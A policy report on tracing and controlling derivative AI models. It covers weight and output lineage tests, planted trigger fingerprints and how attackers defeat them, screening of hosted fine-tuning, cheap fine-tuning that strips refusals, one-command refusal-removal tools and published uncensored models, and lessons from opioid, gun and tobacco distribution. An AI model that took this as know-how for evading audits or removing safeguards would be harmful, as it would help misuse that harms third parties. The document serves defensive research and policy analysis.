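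The second version has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, but on 141 independent pairs its results were distributed much as valid p-values should be. It still detected related models after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning a larger model (removing some of its weights), and the test identified which of the larger model's layers each layer came from. Zhu and colleagues also found shared components in StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose makers took some of its layers from Mistral-7B.

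Distillation leaves no such trace. The new model starts from its own random weights, so the test treats it and the original as independent. Even if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's answers, as US agencies allege, comparing the two models' weights would not show it.

### Comparing outputs

A company may offer its fine-tune only through an API, so outsiders cannot inspect the weights. Nikolić and colleagues test whether a suspect model is related to a possible parent using only the models' answers. They send thousands of short random prompts to both and count how often the two give the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, because they learned from similar text. The test therefore finds a relationship only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with any of a set of control models.

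Suppose a suspect model agrees with its possible parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 40%. Chance would normally move this gap by little more than one percentage point, so a gap of ten points is strong evidence that the suspect came from that parent. The researchers apply a stricter threshold when they use more control models, since each comparison could produce a false alarm.

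In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the method found 80% to 90% of the derivatives using 3,000 prompts, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. Choosing more informative prompts gave similar accuracy with only 500. Adding prompts did not always help, because the test began to detect unrelated models that behaved alike. The control models mattered even more. In the more varied of two collections, using only four randomly chosen controls reduced the share of correct positive results to below 10%. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the models that cause most concern about misuse.

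A developer can use more information about its own model than an outsider can. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that chooses prompts using the parent model's internal scores for each possible next token, but needs only text from the suspect model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order in which the developer's model was trained on its documents. Models tend to retain recent training material better, so if the suspect also retains documents better the later they came in that order, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. This test gives an exact p-value, but requires either many answers from the suspect or training additional models. To let an outsider verify the result, the developer could disclose only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

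Nikolić et al. and *Stemma* both assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. Heavy retraining can also erase the behavioral similarity between a fine-tune and its source. Distillation could cause a false match, since a model trained to imitate another's answers may look like a fine-tune of it.

### Planted fingerprints

Before release, a developer can also train the model to give a specific, unusual reply to a secret prompt, called a trigger. The developer can later send the trigger to a suspect model and check for that reply, without access to the model's weights. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same reply by chance. If the chance of a false match were one in 1,000 for each of three independent triggers, the chance of matching all three would be one in a billion.

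The usual measure is the fingerprint success rate, the share of triggers that still produce the planted reply. Results after fine-tuning vary widely. *DNF* (2026) reports that after two further rounds of training, the success rate of one older method, Chain & Hash, fell to 0%, while that of another, Instructional Fingerprinting, stayed at 100%. *KinGuard* (2026) also found that fine-tuning erased Chain & Hash, but got unreliable results from a version of Instructional Fingerprinting. In *CTCC* (2025), a newer fingerprint survived most fine-tuning experiments, but its success rate fell to about 41% in one.

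Results also conflict for merging, which combines the weights of two models. KinGuard's own fingerprint stayed near 100% after merging, and *EverTracer* (2025) also reports strong results. Merging quickly erased Instructional Fingerprinting in KinGuard's experiments, but the same method held up well in DNF's, which used a different base model. The fingerprint in *ForgetMark* (2026) withstood merging but faded with further training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprint survived compression of the weights to 8-bit numbers. Most of these papers promote their own method, which tends to perform best, so a developer should test any fingerprint on its own model before relying on it.

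They also mostly test ordinary changes rather than determined attempts at removal. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that attackers can often defeat planted fingerprints.

| | Declared lineage | Weights | Outputs | Planted fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The published record | Weights of both models | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and controls | Answers from the suspect, and the secret triggers |
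| After further training | Works if the fine-tuner names the parent | Survived 750 billion tokens | Usually works; heavy retraining can hide the link | 0% to 100% of triggers, depending on the method and model |
| After merging | Works if the maker names every parent | Found layers copied from another model | Depends on how much of the parent's behaviour remains | Near 100% for some methods; others vanish |
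| After compression | The new file needs a new signature | Survived pruning | Depends on how much of the parent's behaviour remains | One method survived 8-bit storage |
| After distillation | Works if the maker names the source | Treats the models as independent | May mistake the copy for a fine-tune | Probably lost, unless the training prompts included the trigger |

### False alarms in a registry

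A website, developer or regulator could use these tests to build a registry of which models descend from which. Even a small false-alarm rate would put many false links in the registry, because most models in a large collection do not descend from a given parent.

Suppose the registry searches 100,000 models for fine-tunes of a particular model, and 100 of them are. A test that detects 95% of fine-tunes would correctly flag 95. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 99,900 models, it would produce 999 false alarms, and only about 9% of the flagged models would be actual fine-tunes. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and about 90% of the flags would be correct.

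The accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues report would not carry over to such a registry. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of 531 models were derivatives, so true matches were common. False alarms also increase with the number of possible parents. If the registry checked all 100,000 models against 50 parents, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% over those five million comparisons would produce about 500 wrong flags.

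A registry should therefore not remove a model or publicly accuse its maker based on one quick test. It could use output comparison to select about 1,100 suspect models, then compare weights wherever it can download them. If the second test wrongly flagged 0.01% of unrelated models, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would probably clear all 999 false alarms. Models available only through an API would need a different second test, such as checking for a planted fingerprint.

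The second test can't recover the five derivatives that the first one missed. The missed derivatives would probably include the cases that matter most, because someone who has broken a developer's conditions has more reason to disguise a model than someone who forgot to fill in the "base model" field.

### What a match proves

A match in the weights shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 will match each other even if neither developer has seen the other's model. To establish who copied whom, an investigator needs release dates, training records or an earlier common ancestor to compare with both.

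A match also does not show that a fine-tune is unsafe. A hospital's model for writing discharge letters and a model trained to help with cyberattacks could descend from the same parent and match it equally well. Telling them apart requires testing how they behave. Whether either model breaks a condition of use depends on what the developer allowed.

Tracing a model's lineage also doesn't identify who leaked it. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, descended from Llama 2. Information about the leaker came instead from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who said in 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access was responsible. A different fingerprint in each customer's copy could have shown whose copy had leaked, but not whether an employee, a contractor or an intruder had taken it.

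## Can a channel prevent unsafe modification?

Tracing can reveal that someone retrained a model, but only after the fact. An authorized channel might prevent the retraining, or at least keep the result from running, if someone in the channel controls the machines. A hospital that wants a model fine-tuned on its discharge letters could upload them to a cloud service that does the training and keeps the weights, or have a locked copy of the model installed in its own data centre. It could also download an open-weight model and train it without asking anyone.

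### Hosted fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can screen the training examples, test the finished model and refuse to run it. A 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation describes software that scans the uploaded examples and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. Microsoft then tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* also describes checks on all the company's fine-tuned models.

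Without such checks, removing a model's safeguards can cost almost nothing. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, reported that researchers needed only ten training examples, less than $0.20, and the public fine-tuning API to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with a wide range of harmful requests.

That model is now obsolete, but its successors have the same weakness. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of GPT models, all made through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. The harmful ones had passed the existing checks, and basic content moderation of their training data caught none of them.

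The researchers then gave the job to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. It gave each fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model. At a threshold where 1% of the audits of harmless models raised a false alarm, the best version of the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful ones.

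At the same false-alarm rate, an agent that could only question the two models caught 1.4% of the harmful fine-tunes, while one that could only read the training data caught 23.1%. If a cloud provider does the fine-tuning and doesn't share the data, the model's developer will therefore have trouble checking the result.

Ordinary safety tests can also miss a model that misbehaves only when someone asks in a particular way. In an example from Egler and colleagues, a standard set of 330 harmful prompts produced harmful answers 4% of the time, but a version of the set adapted to the attack did so 57% of the time.

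Suppose a cloud provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, 20 of them harmful. At the published rates, the agent would catch about 11 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. Staff could review 111 flagged jobs by hand, so the agent would be useful. But an attacker with three accounts would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one harmful fine-tune past the agent, if the audits were independent. These estimates are rough because the 1% false-alarm rate comes from only five harmless models.

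### Safeguards that weaken by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm. For example, a model that a hospital trains only on discharge letters could become more willing to explain how to make a poison. Stanford HAI found this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo with harmless training data. Egler and colleagues attribute some of their agent's apparent false alarms to the same effect, because the agent had detected real weaknesses in models that nobody had tried to corrupt.

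The effect of fine-tuning on safety is hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports tests of 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Harmfulness scores varied even among versions trained on the same data with the same settings, because fine-tuning involves random choices. The scores also changed with the randomness setting used to generate the answers. A host that tests a model once may therefore pass or fail it partly by luck.

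In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier one trained on the same data, with the same random seed and settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Such errors inconvenience honest customers and give a host a commercial reason to loosen its tests.

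### Which models can customers still fine-tune?

OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning from general sale. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July it also excluded those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. Remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Microsoft offers one form of fine-tuning for GPT-5, by invitation only, but that model dates from August 2025 and is well behind OpenAI's best.

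Google still sells fine-tuning, though apparently not for its strongest models. In an entry dated 20 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, two days after the release of Gemini 4 Neon. The notes on three Gemini 4 models list their features at length without mentioning fine-tuning, which suggests that Google doesn't offer it for them, though the notes don't explicitly rule it out.

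Anthropic has offered less fine-tuning access. When AWS published *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Bedrock was the only managed service for fine-tuning Claude, and it offered only Anthropic's smallest model, Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic retired that model on 20 April 2026, according to the reference page *Claude Haiku 3*.

Not selling fine-tuning protects a closed model more reliably than screening does. It may also lead customers who need a specialised model to use open-weight models, for which no one is required to do any screening.

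### Locked copies on a partner's premises

An on-site installation puts the weights on the customer's premises, so the developer has to rely on encryption (like that protecting on-site Gemini), the software that controls the machine, and audits.

A developer could still permit some fine-tuning on such a machine. Google Cloud's hosted service uses adapter tuning, which trains a relatively small set of additional numbers and combines them with the original model. The same technique could let an on-site customer adapt a model whose main weights stay locked. But the lock would not stop harmful training through the permitted software. Someone would still have to screen the data and test each adapter, and the customer would have to do this if no records leave the building.

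An audit could compare the adapters on the customer's machine with a list of approved ones. It would miss any unauthorized adapter the customer had already removed, and it might take place months after the harm. If someone leaked a copy of the weights, as an employee of one of Mistral's customers did, the locks and audits would not apply to that copy.

### What open-weight licences require

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these technical controls. Anyone running the model can trivially disable the filters around it, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. The developer can still attach a licence, and some licences have conditions meant to apply to everyone who later receives the model.

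According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Google's licence for its Gemma models banned certain uses, including generating pornography, and required anyone who passed on Gemma or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. This requirement is a flow-down clause like those in a reseller's contract, except that the developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model and so can't check whether they comply.

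Other licences require a large company to name the model it built on, or to get permission before hosting it commercially. A hosting rule can recreate an authorized channel for businesses that operate openly, because the developer can see who is selling its model. It has little effect on people who run the model at home.

Many developers instead choose standard open-source licences, which can't restrict use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that discriminate between fields of activity. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such a licence often overrides a use policy the developer adds to the model. The paper also argues that copyright may not protect model weights, because it requires a human author. Without copyright protection, a developer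 would find it harder to enforce any licence against someone who never agreed to it.

### How licence terms disappear

Even valid licence terms can influence only the people who receive them. On Hugging Face, a fine-tune often carries a different licence from its parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes a drift from commercial licences toward permissive ones, which allow almost any use, and copyleft ones, which require derivatives to stay open. It concludes that pressure toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

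More licence terms disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into code on the software-sharing site GitHub. They examined 362,424 links between a model and an application and judged that 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's licence. Applications kept AI-specific licences, which usually contain use restrictions, in only 0.4% of cases.

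The 35.5% depends heavily on how one reads those AI-specific licences. Conflicts involving other types of licence affected only about 5% of the links. The conflict rate was 3.2% under a European Commission rule set that largely ignores AI-specific terms, and 1.1% under rules from an earlier study. Many applications also download the model from Hugging Face, where the user can still read the original licence, instead of including a copy. The study therefore shows that application developers rarely repeat a model's restrictions, but it doesn't show that a third of them use the model in a forbidden way.

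Developers often fail to pass on much simpler terms. Permissive licences generally ask people who redistribute a work to keep the licence text and a copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that did come with complete documents, only 5.75% kept the notice. If programmers don't pass on a notice that is easy to copy, a model's developer can't expect them to pass on a list of forbidden uses.

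### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. It had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own and didn't name the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

*Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the news came out after Moonshot's employees examined Composer 2. They may not have needed statistical tests for tracing models. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, from a less established site, reports that someone had found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl".

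Both companies confirmed the connection. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced Moonshot's statement of 20 March, in which the company congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's co-founder, Aman Sanger, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Lee Robinson, another Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and that Cursor had done the rest.

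Kimi K2.5's public licence reportedly requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor's reported revenue was above $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, so it should have displayed the name if the public licence applied. But The Decoder reports that Cursor licensed the model commercially through Fireworks, and that agreement may have had different terms. Moonshot didn't accuse Cursor of a breach in its statement.

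Fireworks was well placed to know what was happening, because Cursor used its platform to train and run the model. Moonshot could confirm that the arrangement was authorized. But Cursor's customers weren't informed through the channel which model they were using, and if Moonshot's employees had to investigate, evidently not everyone at Moonshot had been informed either.

The companies' statements covered credit and commercial rights, but not whether Composer 2 still refuses the requests that Kimi K2.5 refuses, or whether Moonshot or Fireworks had tested this. Fireworks could have made such a test a condition of service, but Cursor could then have downloaded the weights and trained them elsewhere. The relationship continued, and Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, is also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

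### Public models without safeguards

Some people modify open-weight models to remove their refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies of them, many of which can run on an ordinary computer. The counts are of web pages, some of which may contain the same weights, and an AI model sorted the search results. Together, the models and copies make up well under 1% of the roughly two million models on the site.

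The number of published models with their refusals removed is growing quickly. A tool released in late 2025 made it possible to remove refusals with a single command. People published about 89 of these models a month before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. Automation has made skill much less important, and someone who downloads an already modified model needs almost none. The same report warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

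10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

Companies sell such models too. Venice.ai, an aggregator, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Venice also offers Claude and GPT models, so when Claude refuses a request, the customer can send it to the Mistral version from the same account.

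### Hosting sites as gatekeepers

Hugging Face can remove the models it distributes, though it doesn't train most of them. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a similar library. Open-weight developers can't recall their models, so these libraries are the closest thing to a control point.

The strongest argument for using distribution channels as a control point is that distribution is much more concentrated than production. More than 1,000 accounts published models without safeguards, most of them only one each, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, though 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it. Applications are also concentrated, with 43% mentioning Ollama in their instructions and 30% relying on one family of models that Ollama's library offers by default.

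Convenience also seems to matter more than supply. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in modified models, at about the time Ollama's library matured. If that library dropped the most popular family, some casual users might not bother to look elsewhere. This is only an inference from timing. A better test would compare the number of new applications before and after a removal.

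Deleting the original upload of a modified model usually leaves copies under other accounts or on other sites, since each model had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can also upload it again. Sites would also have to find the models. 10a Labs searched mainly for revealing keywords and known producers, but uploaders could choose blander names if sites began deleting what those searches found. Testing every upload would avoid that problem, but it would be expensive and would also flag models whose safeguards had weakened by accident.

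### Building resistance into the weights

Developers could instead try to make the model itself hard to corrupt. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail or make the model useless. This would have a great advantage over filters and licences because it would protect every copy, including one on a stranger's laptop.

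Prevention is not yet dependable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls technical protections for open-weight models immature and says research on resistance to harmful fine-tuning is still under way. The attacker also has the easier task, because the developer must anticipate every kind of retraining before release, while the attacker can try many kinds in private and needs only one to work.

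The 2025 report cites evidence that removing harmful topics from a model's original training data gives more robust protection. If a model never learned how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals won't make it reveal that information. But an attacker who has the missing material can add it through further training or put it in the prompt. Filtering is also a poor fit for cybersecurity, because defenders need to know much of what attackers know.

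The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that evaluators test an open-weight model under malicious fine-tuning to find out how dangerous it could become. The developer would have to do this before publishing the weights, while it could still withhold them.

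## What have licensed dealers in medicines, guns and tobacco achieved?

AI developers have not used authorized channels long enough to show how much misuse these channels prevent. Licensed sale of medicines, guns and tobacco has a much longer record. In each of these trades, much of the illicit supply has at some point been genuine products that a manufacturer lawfully sold to an approved buyer. AI developers face the same problem of diversion when relays obtain accounts from real customers.

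### How registered distributors supplied the opioid epidemic

A US company that distributes opioid painkillers to pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). It must also have a system for identifying suspicious orders, including those of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and must report them to the DEA. The company can then refuse a suspicious order, or investigate and ship it if the investigation removes the suspicion. The DEA combines reports from many distributors, so a company doesn't have to prove that a pharmacy is breaking the law before reporting an order.

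Registered distributors and pharmacy chains nevertheless supplied 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, according to DEA shipment records that The Washington Post went to court to obtain and published in 2019. Six companies handled about three-quarters of the pills. A congressional committee found that distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills in about ten years to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, or nearly 7,000 for each of the town's roughly 3,000 residents.

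*Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017) describes how the safeguards failed inside one distributor, which sold medicines to pharmacies across the country. In that ruling, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the DEA's decision to revoke Masters' registration. The DEA had first accused Masters in 2008 of filling suspicious orders from internet pharmacies. Masters then paid $500,000 to settle the case and promised to build a better monitoring system.

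The new system was sensible as designed. For each drug, a computer program set a pharmacy's limit at the most doses it had ordered in any one of the previous six months. If an order took the pharmacy over the limit, the program held that order. An employee then had to call the pharmacy, check its explanation independently and obtain a list of everything it had dispensed in the past month. Masters also sent people to look for signs of illegal sales, such as a car park full of out-of-state cars.

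In practice, employees often deleted held orders, or reduced them until the program no longer held them and then shipped them. This may have kept some pills off the market, but it also hid from the DEA that a pharmacy had tried to buy an unusual amount. One pharmacy said its orders were large because it was in a building with 60 doctors, and Masters didn't ask whether those doctors would prescribe strong opioids. The same pharmacy was paying Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32. Employees sometimes recorded that they were filling an order "with reservation", but did not report the order.

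Another weakness was that once Masters had shipped an unusually large month's supply, that amount became the pharmacy's new limit, and the program would not flag the same quantity again. An AI provider that looks for unusual usage by comparing an account with its own recent history could make the same mistake.

The employees who decided whether an order was suspicious worked for the company that would profit from filling it. An integrator that receives alerts about its own paying customers has the same conflict of interest. The DEA had an independent source of evidence, because distributors had to report their opioid shipments to the agency, including those they did not consider suspicious. But it published its decision to revoke Masters' registration only in September 2015, nearly seven years after its first accusation, and the appeal lasted until June 2017.

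Distributors could partly defend themselves by arguing that the rules were vague. Even the DEA's administrative judge had concluded that Masters substantially complied, because she thought an order needed reporting only if diversion was likely. The head of the agency overruled her, reasoning that suspicion requires much less evidence. *DEA Administrative Decisions* (Hull, 2018) notes that the industry was still complaining about unclear reporting rules after the appeals court's decision, while critics argued that a recent law had weakened the DEA's power to suspend a company immediately. The vague rules did not excuse deleting orders, but they made it harder for the DEA to act against companies that had behaved less blatantly.

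For years the penalties were also small. McKesson, one of the largest distributors, paid $13.25 million in 2008 and $150 million in 2017 to settle accusations that it had failed to report suspicious orders. The second payment was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. The cost rose only after thousands of local governments sued. In 2021 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years.

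That settlement also requires the three companies to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipment data. Previously, a pharmacy could buy a moderate amount from each of three distributors without any of them seeing the total. A customer can exploit the same gap by splitting misuse among Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and AI companies have no comparable clearinghouse for customer activity.

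Restricting the supply of prescription opioids also caused harm. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, changed the pill to make it harder to crush and inject. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states and found that heroin deaths rose faster where misuse of OxyContin had been more common before the change. Many users had evidently switched to a more dangerous drug that no licensed company sold.

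### What package tracing can and cannot catch

A separate US law, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, deals with counterfeit, stolen and contaminated medicines. Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies may trade only with companies that hold the required licence or registration. Each package of most prescription drugs must have a unique serial number in a machine-readable code, and each company must pass electronic records to the next when it sells the package.

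Congress gave companies ten years to prepare, but many were not ready when the final requirements took effect in November 2023. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement for a year and then granted further exemptions. The exemptions for manufacturers, distributors and large pharmacies ended at different times in 2025. The FDA set the exemption for small pharmacies to end on 27 November 2026, so tracing of individual packages has only just reached the last part of the chain.

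Package tracing would not have stopped the opioid shipments. A genuine bottle that went from a registered distributor to a registered pharmacy would have passed every check, even if the pharmacy sold its contents to dealers. Tracing shows only where a package has been and whether the companies that handled it had permission. To find out whether a pharmacy is selling to addicts, someone has to look at how much it buys and who its customers are. A record that a prompt reached Claude through an authorized reseller has the same limitation.

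### The gun dealers behind most traces

US gun dealers need a federal licence, and since 1998 they have had to request a background check before selling to a member of the public. ATF, the federal firearms bureau, was responsible for inspecting licence holders, including manufacturers and importers. Their number reached 284,117 in 1992, according to ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000).

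ATF's *Following the Gun* (2000) observes that almost every gun US criminals use starts as a legal product with a serial number and a paper record. When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it. ATF uses the serial number to find the manufacturer, which identifies the wholesaler, which identifies the dealer, whose records name the first buyer. In 2000, a trace took 11.4 days on average. It normally ends with the first buyer, even if the gun later changed hands.

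ATF (2000) used these traces to look for problem dealers. Of the 83,272 dealers active in 1998, about 86% had no guns traced to them that year. The 1,020 dealers (1.2%) with ten or more traces accounted for 57.4% of all traces, and 132 dealers accounted for 27.2%. If these dealers were careless or corrupt, a few hundred inspections could do more good than tens of thousands chosen at random.

But a dealer can have many traces just because it sells many guns. Suppose one dealer sells 5,000 guns and police recover 1% of them, while another sells 100 and police recover 10%. The first has 50 traces and the second has ten, although a gun from the second is ten times as likely to end up in a crime. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* found that 10% of the state's dealers accounted for 95% of the crime guns, but that the concentration was much weaker after adjusting for each dealer's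 sales.

*Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* followed handguns sold in California between 1996 and 2021. A dealer's sales volume predicted which guns became crime guns, but so did the share of its recent sales that had already become crime guns and the share of its buyers who had failed a background check. Inspectors can therefore use traces to choose which dealers to visit, provided they consider rates as well as totals. A cloud provider reviewing its resellers should likewise compare each reseller's banned accounts with its total accounts, or it will mostly investigate the largest resellers.

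Traces also don't show that a dealer broke the law. ATF examined its trafficking investigations involving young people from mid-1996 to the end of 1998. About half involved a straw purchaser, someone who buys a gun for another person. Licensed dealers were trafficking in only 6% of the cases, while 21% involved guns stolen from dealers. In the first year of the national background-check system, the FBI handled about five million checks and blocked nearly 90,000 sales, but a straw purchaser can pass the check because their own record is clean. Relays use the same method when they recruit real people to complete an identity check.

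Inspections were too rare to make up for this. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* cites estimates that ATF audits between 12% and 40% of dealers in a five-year period, and that most dealers it finds breaking the rules keep their licences.

### A Milwaukee dealer, and stings in three cities

A dealer can often recognise a straw purchase, for example when one person chooses the gun and another fills in the form. Two studies tested whether criminals get fewer new guns when dealers become more careful.

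Badger Guns & Ammo, a shop near Milwaukee, stopped selling small, cheap handguns in May 1999, after news reports that police had traced more crime guns to it than to any other US dealer. In *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals* (2006), Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli examined guns that Milwaukee police recovered within a year of sale, which had probably passed quickly from dealer to criminal. After the change, the number of these guns from Badger fell by about three-quarters, and the number from all dealers fell by 44%. Other shops evidently did not replace most of the lost supply, at least at first.

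The improvement did not last. In 2003 Congress restricted the release of trace data, so the public could no longer easily learn which dealers had the most traces. Webster and colleagues (2012) found that the number of guns passing quickly from the same dealer to criminals then roughly tripled. One shop is too small a sample to prove that secrecy caused the increase, but the explanation is plausible because bad publicity had prompted the original change.

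The second study, *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals* (2006), by Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, examined stings in Chicago in 1998 and in Detroit and Gary, Indiana, in 1999. Officers posed as straw purchasers and made the illegal purpose of the sale obvious, and the cities then sued dealers who had sold to them. The study compared the three cities with others that had not run stings. The supply of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by about 46% in Chicago and more gradually in Detroit, but did not change significantly in Gary.

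These are large effects for cheap interventions. But both studies measured new guns, not shootings, and a criminal who can't get a new gun may buy an old one. The stings also came with lawsuits and heavy news coverage, so the studies can't isolate their effect. A developer could run similar tests on its resellers by sending a buyer who claims to need a model for fraud, or whose company plainly belongs to a parent in an unsupported region.

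### Smith & Wesson's attempt to bind its dealers

In March 2000 the gun manufacturer Smith & Wesson tried to impose conditions on dealers through its own contracts. Facing lawsuits from many cities, it agreed with the federal government and several local governments to sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. A customer buying several handguns would take one home at once and wait 14 days for the others. The company also promised to act against dealers if a disproportionate number of crime guns were traced to them, which would have given it a reason to study the traces.

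The code failed before anyone could measure its effect. Gun owners boycotted the company, and many dealers refused to sign because they could sell other manufacturers' guns without the extra rules. No other large manufacturer joined. In May 2001 Smith & Wesson's British owner sold it for $15 million, after paying more than $112 million for it in 1987. George W. Bush was president by then, and his administration did not enforce the agreement.

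A developer that imposes strict conditions on resellers runs a similar risk if they can sell a competitor's model instead. Its bargaining power depends on how badly they need its product. Anthropic got AWS and Google to monitor customers of its strongest models, which suggests it had much more power over them than Smith & Wesson had over a gun shop. It might have less power over an aggregator that already offers 300 other models, or over any reseller if another developer released an equally good model without the conditions.

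### Manufacturers that paid for seized cigarettes

In the 1990s smugglers brought large quantities of genuine Western cigarettes into the European Union without paying tax. The European Commission and ten member states sued Philip Morris and other manufacturers in US courts, accusing them of involvement. The courts dismissed the smuggling claims. While the dispute continued, the two sides negotiated the European Commission's *Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement and General Release* (2004).

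Philip Morris agreed to pay about $1 billion over 12 years and to follow rules much stricter than those in any AI developer's published reseller terms. According to the European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016), the company had to investigate each buyer before selling to it, supply no more cigarettes than smokers in the intended market were likely to buy, and put a code on each case of 10,000 cigarettes so that investigators could identify its first buyer.

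The most unusual rule made Philip Morris pay for leaks. When customs officers seized at least 50,000 of its genuine cigarettes, the company owed the tax that a legal sale would have raised, even if nobody could show that it was at fault. If seizures in a year passed a set threshold, it owed five times the tax on the excess. Japan Tobacco International, British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco later signed similar agreements. Together, the four companies made more than 80% of the cigarettes sold legally in the EU.

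Seizures of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes fell by 84%, from 116 million in 2006 to 19 million in 2014. But the market research company Euromonitor estimated that the overall illicit market grew from 64 billion to 66 billion cigarettes in the five years to 2014, while legal sales shrank. Smugglers had turned to counterfeits and to "cheap whites", obscure brands that are made legally outside the EU but have no legal distribution inside it. In 2013, eight of the ten brands that customs seized most often were cheap whites. The Commission concluded that the agreement had brought no benefit to public health.

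### Did the payments cause the fall?

The Commission says it cannot prove the agreement caused the fall in seizures. Border checks, prices and smokers' tastes all changed in the same period. Contraband was declining before the agreement, as the European Commission (2004) said when announcing it. The timing of the fall also raises doubt, because almost all of it came at least five years after the company signed. Customs seized 123 million genuine Philip Morris cigarettes in 2009, more than in 2006.

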